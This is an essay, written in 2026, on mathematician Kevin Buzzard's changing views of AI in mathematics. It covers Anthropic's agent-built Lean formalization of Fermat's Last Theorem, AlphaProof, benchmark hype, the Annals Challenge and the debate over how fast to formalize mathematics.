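The run lasted from 7 to 17 August. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes dozens of Claude agents working in parallel under Tianyi Peng, a researcher at the company. In earlier attempts the agents had lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The team then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform designed by Peng's group at Columbia University. It keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies, so an agent can choose a statement, prove it and leave it for the others to use. The agents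 proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses about 29,500. The code has over 13.4 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib.

People occasionally told the agents what to prioritize but wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the agents could badly misjudge their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the remaining work on a theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening.

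Claude followed a 1995 account by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor of the original Wiles and Taylor–Wiles argument. In outline:

1. Suppose aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for a prime p and positive whole numbers a, b and c. These numbers give an elliptic curve, the Frey curve, with equation y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).
2. Mazur's work shows that a certain system of symmetries attached to the curve and to p does not break into smaller pieces.
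3. The argument of Wiles and Taylor shows that the curve is modular, meaning that it corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric function.
4. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then produces a modular form of a particular kind, weight 2 and level 2. No such form exists, so a, b and c cannot exist either.

Anthropic's version of this argument works only for p ≥ 17. Ernst Kummer proved the theorem in the 19th century for regular primes, which satisfy a technical condition, and Best, Birkbeck, Brasca and Rodriguez had already formalized that case. The smallest irregular prime is 37, so the two results together cover every odd prime. Exponent 4 has a classical proof, and these cases suffice because every exponent above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime.

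The opening reduction follows the blueprint, a detailed written plan of the proof, from Buzzard's project. Anthropic says that 106 of the files adapt code from his project and the regular-primes project. The AI run was therefore fast partly because it built on years of human work on Mathlib and FLT.

On the machine Anthropic lent Buzzard, the code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, and it passed comparator's check. Asher puts the build at about five and a half hours and the comparator check at another 15.

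Buzzard wrote on Xena that the formalization "tells us essentially nothing" mathematically, since he was already 99.9% sure of the theorem and Claude had followed the early literature. He was much more excited about what it showed about autoformalization. If AI could work through thousands of pages in 11 days, he expected it to formalize new research as it appeared and to expose incomplete arguments in the Langlands program. He would then find out whether his "paranoia" about his own field was justified.

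Buzzard's project continues because Anthropic achieved only some of the project's aims. The company went well beyond his promise to reduce FLT to results known in the 1980s, but it did not formalize the modern proof. Anthropic says its code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Buzzard is still adding definitions to the library, and he doubted that Anthropic would write the document explaining the modern proof. These are good reasons to continue, though they depend much more on the value of a library and an explanation than on any need to check FLT.

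### How fast to formalize everything

On 16 October 2026 Buzzard and six colleagues, including Avigad, turned that view into a general argument. They support formalizing nearly all of mathematics, with a great deal of help from AI, but object to doing it as quickly as possible. A formal proof of a theorem that nobody doubts, they argue, is "not worth much if nobody uses it". They want formal mathematics that people can generalize, connect to other fields and improve. They think Anthropic's FLT code "probably has little ongoing value".

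That sounds very different from what Buzzard told Anthropic six weeks earlier, that AI formalizations were now "robust enough to be built upon". The two views can be reconciled, because Claude's later theorems did build on thousands of its earlier ones, but an outsider who wants to use the code will find many prerequisites only in the special cases that FLT needed. Even Asher, who wants to formalize everything now, says that building on it would be difficult.

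The joint post's other main example is sphere packing. Maryna Viazovska had found the densest way to pack spheres in 8 dimensions, and then with collaborators in 24, and a team was formalizing her work in Lean. The post says that the company Math, Inc. "tried to hijack" the project in February 2026 with AI-generated code. The team kept working on the 8-dimensional result, found that the code wasn't worth the effort of cleaning up, and threw it away. They then did the work properly, still using AI. Sidharth Hariharan, who works on the project, made a similar distinction between checking a result and making it part of the shared body of mathematics. One part of Hariharan (2026), *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, is titled "Canonising a Verification".

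The authors go further and argue that a "lousy formalization" is worse than none. They fear that a huge, badly made library would waste millions of dollars, discourage good research and make it hard for anyone to start again. The sphere-packing episode is good evidence that unusable code has little value to its potential users. It is weaker evidence of lasting damage, because the team discarded the code and carried on. Hales also gives more weight to correctness by itself. He values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability", and he counts the 8- and 24-dimensional results among formalized theorems.

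Those who want to move faster argue that AI systems will soon produce more mathematics than people can read. Asher argues that machines can build only on what somebody has formalized. His example is OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The new argument is short but relies on class field theory, a deep part of number theory that Mathlib lacked. A formalization that assumed two results from that theory took about 33,000 lines, while a complete one took 1.2 million. Asher would rather see such background formalized once than have every project rebuild it. He supports Jared Duker Lichtman's proposed Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which Lichtman compares to the Human Genome Project and which might need 10 billion lines of Lean. IFP's *The Infinity Project* proposes a $112.5 million grant contest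 to formalize all of mathematics within five years, so that anyone could automatically produce and verify proofs.

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Asher also wants a single public library that defines each concept once. According to Alonso, the joint post estimates that most of mathematics could be formalized within three years, and it calls for more resources for Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems write and review. They differ mainly over who sets the standards and whether those standards should come before the code.

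Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, released on 4 November, presents 16 million lines covering a roughly 7,500-page online reference for algebraic geometry. The company used swarms of AI agents, but it says it built the library for reuse, and it links every Lean declaration to the matching passage in the original. So far, the claim that the library is reusable comes only from Axiom. If other projects start importing it, the joint post's fears about fast AI-written libraries will look exaggerated.

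Many mathematicians have a smaller aim than either side and want to check whether their own papers are right. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) reports that he and his collaborators formalized one of his papers, which is 145 pages long, in about 36 hours, producing 270,000 lines of code. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor wrote *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* for people who want to check results they care about, without necessarily contributing to Mathlib. Buzzard published a post by Taylor (2026) explaining the practice, *Lean for the working mathematician*, on his blog. In his introduction, he said that he would probably not have believed the post if he had seen it in 2024. Code like this can be worth having even if nobody reuses it, because the theorem is new and its author may well have made a mistake.

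## What he has said about AI, from ChatGPT and AlphaProof to 2026

Buzzard was interested in AI long before AI could write a decent proof. One early aim of the Xena Project was to digitize the undergraduate curriculum in Lean, show it to an AI and see whether the AI could become an expert. In *Will Computers Outsmart Mathematicians?*, Buzzard (2021) asked a public audience at Gresham College whether computers or people would be better at mathematics, and said that each had abilities the other lacked.

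### ChatGPT and the primes ending in 7

Buzzard was testing ChatGPT in his talks soon after OpenAI released it in November 2022. In *Mathematics and the computer*, a talk in India on 3 April, Buzzard (2023) gave it 7 out of 10 for a proof that there are infinitely many primes. He then asked it to prove that infinitely many primes end in 7, which is true but much harder to prove.

The easy proof is Euclid's. Multiplying together the primes in any finite list and adding 1 gives a number with a prime factor that is not on the list, because dividing by any prime on the list leaves remainder 1. This argument doesn't carry over directly to primes ending in 7, because a number that ends in 7 and isn't divisible by any prime on the list may have no prime factor ending in 7. For example, 57 is 3 × 19.

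The trick does work for primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. If every prime factor of an odd number left remainder 1, the number would too, so a number with remainder 3 has at least one prime factor that also leaves remainder 3. ChatGPT applied the method to a case where this last step fails, and did not mention the problem. Buzzard called the answer "a disaster", but also said it was much like what an undergraduate would try.

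He told the audience that he couldn't see such systems "scaling to serious mathematics". They were already training on the internet, so he did not see where further improvement would come from. Some computer scientists expected them to prove new theorems by 2030. "Maybe they're right, but I don't see it right now", he wrote on the slide. He added that the 300 undergraduates he taught every year already gave him a system that could do undergraduate mathematics.

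Five days earlier, in *Will computers prove theorems?*, Buzzard (2023) had told undergraduates that he had seen no evidence that language models could have important mathematical ideas. He called an automatic proof of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a famous problem about elliptic curves, "complete science fiction". That conjecture is still open, but the forecasts he doubted came true more than three years before their deadline.

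His positive suggestion, to combine language models with Lean, did better. Language models worked on their own but produced nonsense beyond early undergraduate level, while Lean was accurate but needed a person to write the code, so each could make up for the other's weakness. The best example he could find was a Meta model that had written a Lean proof of half of a 1964 Olympiad problem, showing that 2ⁿ + 1 is never a multiple of 7. (Powers of 2 leave remainder 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7, so adding 1 gives 2, 3 or 5.) His slide described this as high school level and state of the art, with a sad face after each.

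### AlphaProof

The combination improved quickly. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems had together scored 28 points out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. That was a silver-medal score, one point short of gold. AlphaProof, which worked in Lean, solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

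AlphaProof joined a language model to the method behind AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero searches through possible moves from a position on the board. In AlphaProof the position is whatever remains to be proved, and a move is a Lean tactic:

1. A neural network takes the current goal and hypotheses as input, and suggests tactics.
2. Lean runs each tactic. It either reports an error or returns the goals that are left.
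3. The network estimates how hard the remaining goals are, and the search concentrates on the most promising lines.
4. When no goals remain, the proof is complete and the kernel can check it.

To train AlphaProof, DeepMind used a language model to translate a large stock of problems into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove millions of the resulting statements, and learned from each success. Bad translations did little harm, because it could still learn by disproving a false statement. During the contest, it also trained on variations of the problem it was trying to solve.

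The proofs still depended on people translating the contest problems into Lean by hand, and on a library that volunteers had spent years writing. Students sit the IMO in two sessions of 4.5 hours. According to a DeepMind statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company's AI took minutes to solve one problem and up to three days to solve the others.

Buzzard credited AlphaProof's result largely to Lean. In an April 2025 Zulip discussion, he contrasted its "respectable score" with the "abysmal" answers he had seen language models give to the December 2024 Putnam, a hard American undergraduate contest. He therefore sided with those who thought a trusted verifier was a "necessary tool" for further progress.

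### Numbers, proofs and hype

By then he also distrusted language models' results because of how companies measured them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 25% on FrontierMath, a mostly secret set of very hard problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Buzzard responded that month with a blog post, "Can AI do maths yet?". FrontierMath's questions have definite answers, typically numbers, that a computer can mark. Research mathematicians mostly want proofs, and FrontierMath does not test whether a model can write them.

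In the April discussion Buzzard cited the mathematician Daniel Litt's point that guessing an answer can be much easier than proving it correct. For instance, anyone with a computer can add up 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, get about 1.6449, and notice that this matches π²/6, but proving that the sum equals π²/6 takes a real idea. FrontierMath's designers tried to choose questions that nobody could answer without doing the hard mathematics, but we can't tell from a numerical answer alone whether they succeeded.

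Others also came to think they had read too much into o3's score. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* is by someone at the European AI Office who was "really freaked out" by the announcement. Elliot Glazer, the benchmark's main developer, was shocked too and expected o3 to win an easy Olympiad gold. The author calmed down once the public could try o3-mini, a smaller model that scored 20%.

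Buzzard uses "hype" mainly to mean claims about AI's abilities that outsiders have no good way to test. In a 2025 post on Xena, he dismissed as "nonsense" news reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought human-level general AI had arrived or would within a year. In another, he complained that companies were using private test sets to measure mathematical ability. His complaint about evidence is still a good one, but a lack of good evidence for a model's ability doesn't show that the model is weak, and Buzzard underestimated how soon the models would improve.

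### Olympiad gold without Lean

In July 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six IMO problems, enough for gold. Willison notes that both worked without tools or internet access. They wrote their solutions in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate the problems into Lean, which played no part in finding the proofs. Buzzard had called a trusted verifier necessary four months earlier, but these results showed that models could do without one, at least for school-level problems.

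Buzzard did not think gold medals were much evidence of research ability. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, he recalls arriving at Cambridge with an Olympiad gold medal and being in no position to help the research mathematicians there. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organization could not validate the companies' methods or rule out human involvement. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already do, while the sixth was far harder.

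These were sensible reasons not to infer research ability from the medals. But the comparison with a new undergraduate was a poor guide to how soon the language models would move from Olympiad problems to research. They did so in about ten months, while Buzzard had needed years of training.

He still expected progress to depend on formal libraries. In *Accelerating mathematics*, he explained that mathematicians could not even state the Langlands conjectures in Lean, because nobody had written the definition of an automorphic representation. Until somebody did, the only technological help available for the Langlands program was language models, "with their inaccuracies, hallucinations and lies". He concluded that this "will not scale" and proposed paying people to write the missing definitions.

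### "The penny really dropped"

Buzzard's judgment changed most between May and July 2026. He described the change in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (Xena, 20 July 2026). Two months earlier, ChatGPT had disproved Erdős's conjecture about points one unit apart, using a deep theorem of number theory from the 1960s. Buzzard knew many of the mathematicians who vouched for the proof and trusted "a few" of them. His first question was whether anyone had formalized the proof in Lean, and nobody had.

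Within a week the company Logical Intelligence had formalized the proof that the counterexample follows from the 1960s theorem. The theorem takes more than 100 pages to prove and needs much of global class field theory. Buzzard had run a summer school on formalizing class field theory in 2025, when the global case "seemed like a fantasy", and a year later his group had not quite finished even the local case. On 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formalization, which OpenAI's model Sol had written in three weeks. Buzzard found some of the code horrible and some of it decent, but it did prove the hard theorems. He wrote that this was perhaps when "the penny really dropped", and that he now considered large AI-written developments of mathematics inevitable.

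In 2023 he had warned undergraduates that translating proofs into Lean "may remain really hard". Sol's formalization dispelled that doubt. It also undermined his argument in *Accelerating mathematics*, because a language model had now written the kind of formal mathematics he had wanted to pay people to write.

A smaller result impressed him more as a number theorist. About 60 years earlier, Alexander Grothendieck had asked whether a basic fact about finite groups extends to group schemes, their analogues in algebraic geometry. In an ordinary group with 4 elements, combining 4 copies of any element gives the identity. On 11 July a mathematician sent Buzzard a 12-page document with Sol's example of a group scheme of order 4 where this fails. Buzzard had once spent a week working hard on the question.

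Buzzard refused to read the document and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later he received 1,076 lines of Lean written by Anthropic's model Fable. He scanned the code for anything that might delete his files, compiled it, and saw that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib. After these checks, which took less than five minutes, he knew the counterexample was right. Earlier that week, he had read an AI-written exposition and missed a false claim in it, which another AI tool found by producing an explicit counterexample.

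These episodes support a weaker version of what he had said about verifiers. ChatGPT found the Erdős counterexample without Lean, and human experts checked it. With Lean, he needed only five minutes to accept a stranger result from an AI, and he didn't have to trust anybody. DeepMind had kept working with formal proofs, and Lean's timeline for May 2026 lists autonomous proofs of nine Erdős problems by AlphaProof Nexus, a successor to AlphaProof.

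### The Annals Challenge

On 13 August, while Claude's agents were halfway through FLT, Buzzard published a different kind of test. Xena's *The Annals Challenge* introduced 50 Lean statements of important theorems published in the *Annals of Mathematics* in the 2020s. His postdocs wrote the statements with a grant from Renaissance Philanthropy. Each is a headline statement, which is Lean code that states a main theorem without proving it.

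Missing definitions were again the main obstacle. Buzzard's team went through about 250 recent *Annals* papers and listed what Mathlib lacked. He had hoped that a few definitions would come up often, so that his postdocs could start with those, but the team found many that each came up a few times. One paper's main theorem mentions cuspidal automorphic representations. To define these in Lean, somebody first has to define automorphic representations, which need automorphic forms, which need reductive groups, which need unipotent subgroups, and so on. Some definitions also make sense only after somebody has proved a theorem.

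Buzzard had been claiming that fewer than 1,000 new definitions would unlock most of modern mathematics. In *O(1000) definitions for Annals*, Commelin (2026) asked him in February where he got the figure, because Commelin's own guess was at least ten times higher. Buzzard replied that he had counted, and posted a list of about 100 terms. Robin Carlier thought one of them, the K-theory of stable infinity-categories, was at least 100 difficult definitions away from Mathlib. Joseph Myers pointed out that the list had no graph theory and suggested 10,000 definitions for mathematics as a whole, perhaps many more. Buzzard then revised his claim to fewer than 1,000 "key definitions", each of which might need several others. The original number was too low as an estimate of the work, but it is still a useful count of the terms mathematicians need to state their main results.

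The first of the post's two challenges is for humans to state more theorems. The 50 statements cover about 20% of the papers in the *Annals* since 2020, and Buzzard thought getting anywhere near 100% would be formidable. Renaissance Philanthropy's *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements* describes the project's aim as giving AI systems clear targets, including for autoformalizing proofs. Lean's *A counterexample to the periodic tiling conjecture* shows one statement already used this way, on a benchmark with a public leaderboard. An AI system has to replace `sorry` with a proof. The statement is a theorem of Rachel Greenfeld and Terence Tao about a shape whose copies can fill a space without gaps or overlaps, but only in patterns that never repeat.

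This avoids both of Buzzard's complaints about benchmarks, since the questions are public and a correct guess gets no credit. But human proofs of all 50 theorems are already in print, so a high score would show that a system can formalize research, but not necessarily that it can do research itself.

### To grieve, or not to grieve?

By the autumn it was clear, even without benchmarks, that AI could do research mathematics. Buzzard wrote in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (1 October 2026) that he woke up every morning excited about the future of his field, and that many of his colleagues were upset. He sorted their reactions into the first four stages of Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's model of grief. He stressed that he was not criticizing any of them, and that some of them would deny grieving.

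He put the Association for Human Mathematics under denial. It aims to protect mathematics as a human endeavour from what it calls the "threat of artificial intelligence". Its members promise not to publish AI-generated work, and some renounce AI in their research altogether. Peter Scholze, a prominent member, told a panel at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that he will not use AI and will "die on that hill". Scholze asked the Lean community to check his own theorem in 2020, so he does not oppose computers in general. He and Buzzard both signed the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, warns that an unreliable proof can look convincing.

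"Denial" is a poor label for this position. Buzzard himself reports that members joined because they worried about what AI might do to mathematics, the planet or humanity, and a person can have all of those worries while accepting that AI proves hard theorems.

His example of anger was the mathematician Vlad Lazic, and his examples of depression were people he knew. A colleague who works on fluids found the Navier–Stokes news "extremely depressing", and a postdoc was thinking of leaving research. A PhD student wondered what the point was after ChatGPT proved, at the first attempt, a lemma the student had been stuck on. In 2023 Buzzard had proposed almost the same test, saying that if language models couldn't answer the routine questions that come up in a new PhD student's research, they surely couldn't prove interesting new theorems.

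Buzzard put the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a committee of senior mathematicians that includes three Fields medallists, under the heading "Bargaining". OpenAI had told the group that an internal model had produced many significant results, which the company had not released. On 29 September the group responded that it did not endorse the practice, and asked AI companies "to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". It also asked them to release results responsibly and to help pay for the work of understanding those results.

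Omer Reingold, a theoretical computer scientist at Stanford, was harsher about bargaining in *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning* (2026), published the same day. He agreed that pushing back on the companies was important, but thought it dangerous to hope that work could then continue much as before. He offered junior mathematicians his sympathy and told senior ones to "snap out of it".

Buzzard was also angry with OpenAI, for a different reason. According to Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «To grieve, or not to grieve? (Mathematics and AI)»*, Buzzard argued that secrecy about the results amounted to censorship, because it left scientists wasting time on problems the company had already solved. The advisory group's main request would prevent this by having the companies stop, but Buzzard wanted to use AI to reach the limits of present knowledge faster, which requires the companies to publish.

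Five days later OpenAI released its 722 papers. Hart (2026) wrote in *Reports of my death have been exaggerated* that much of the work was probably correct, "albeit appallingly written". The release addressed much of Buzzard's complaint and made the grief worse. Thompson (2026) reports in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a 2022 Fields medallist, cried that night and said of OpenAI, "They have annihilated my field of research".

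### Thurston's argument

Many mathematicians answer all this with William Thurston's 1994 essay "On proof and progress in mathematics". Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, recalls that the essay opens by asking how mathematicians advance human understanding, rather than how they prove theorems. Bessis (2026) begins *The fall of the theorem economy* with Thurston's statement that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves". On this view, a machine that produces true theorems nobody understands leaves most of the work of mathematics undone.

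Scholze gave Buzzard a good example involving the rank of an elliptic curve, which measures how many independent rational solutions its equation has. Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29 and explained the geometry behind it. The newer curves of rank 30 and 31 came only as equations, and Scholze said "We didn't *learn* anything really".

Critics on social media accused mathematicians of moving the goalposts. Buzzard admitted that a few years ago many of his colleagues would have agreed that the biggest prizes go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. But he thought the accusation was unfair, because experts had known for decades that prize-winning work also brought new understanding. Both claims can be true, because hard proofs and new understanding usually came together and few people had to say which they were rewarding.

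The argument is particularly awkward for Buzzard because he came to Lean wanting certainty. AI systems now supply proofs with what he calls "super-human confidence" in their correctness, but with little clue where the ideas came from. He wants to know that as well as whether the proofs are correct.

In *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* (2026), Fernando Borretti rejects the appeal to understanding altogether. He expects AI systems to use new mathematics for science, and the science for engineering, without any human needing to follow it. He thinks companies that insist on keeping a person in the loop will lose to those that don't. He also expects AI to become better than people at choosing problems, teaching, and organizing a library like Mathlib. He may well be right about mathematics that somebody wants to use. His argument has much less force in Buzzard's own field, which Buzzard is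 almost sure will never be useful, and where hardly anyone would want a theorem except to understand it.
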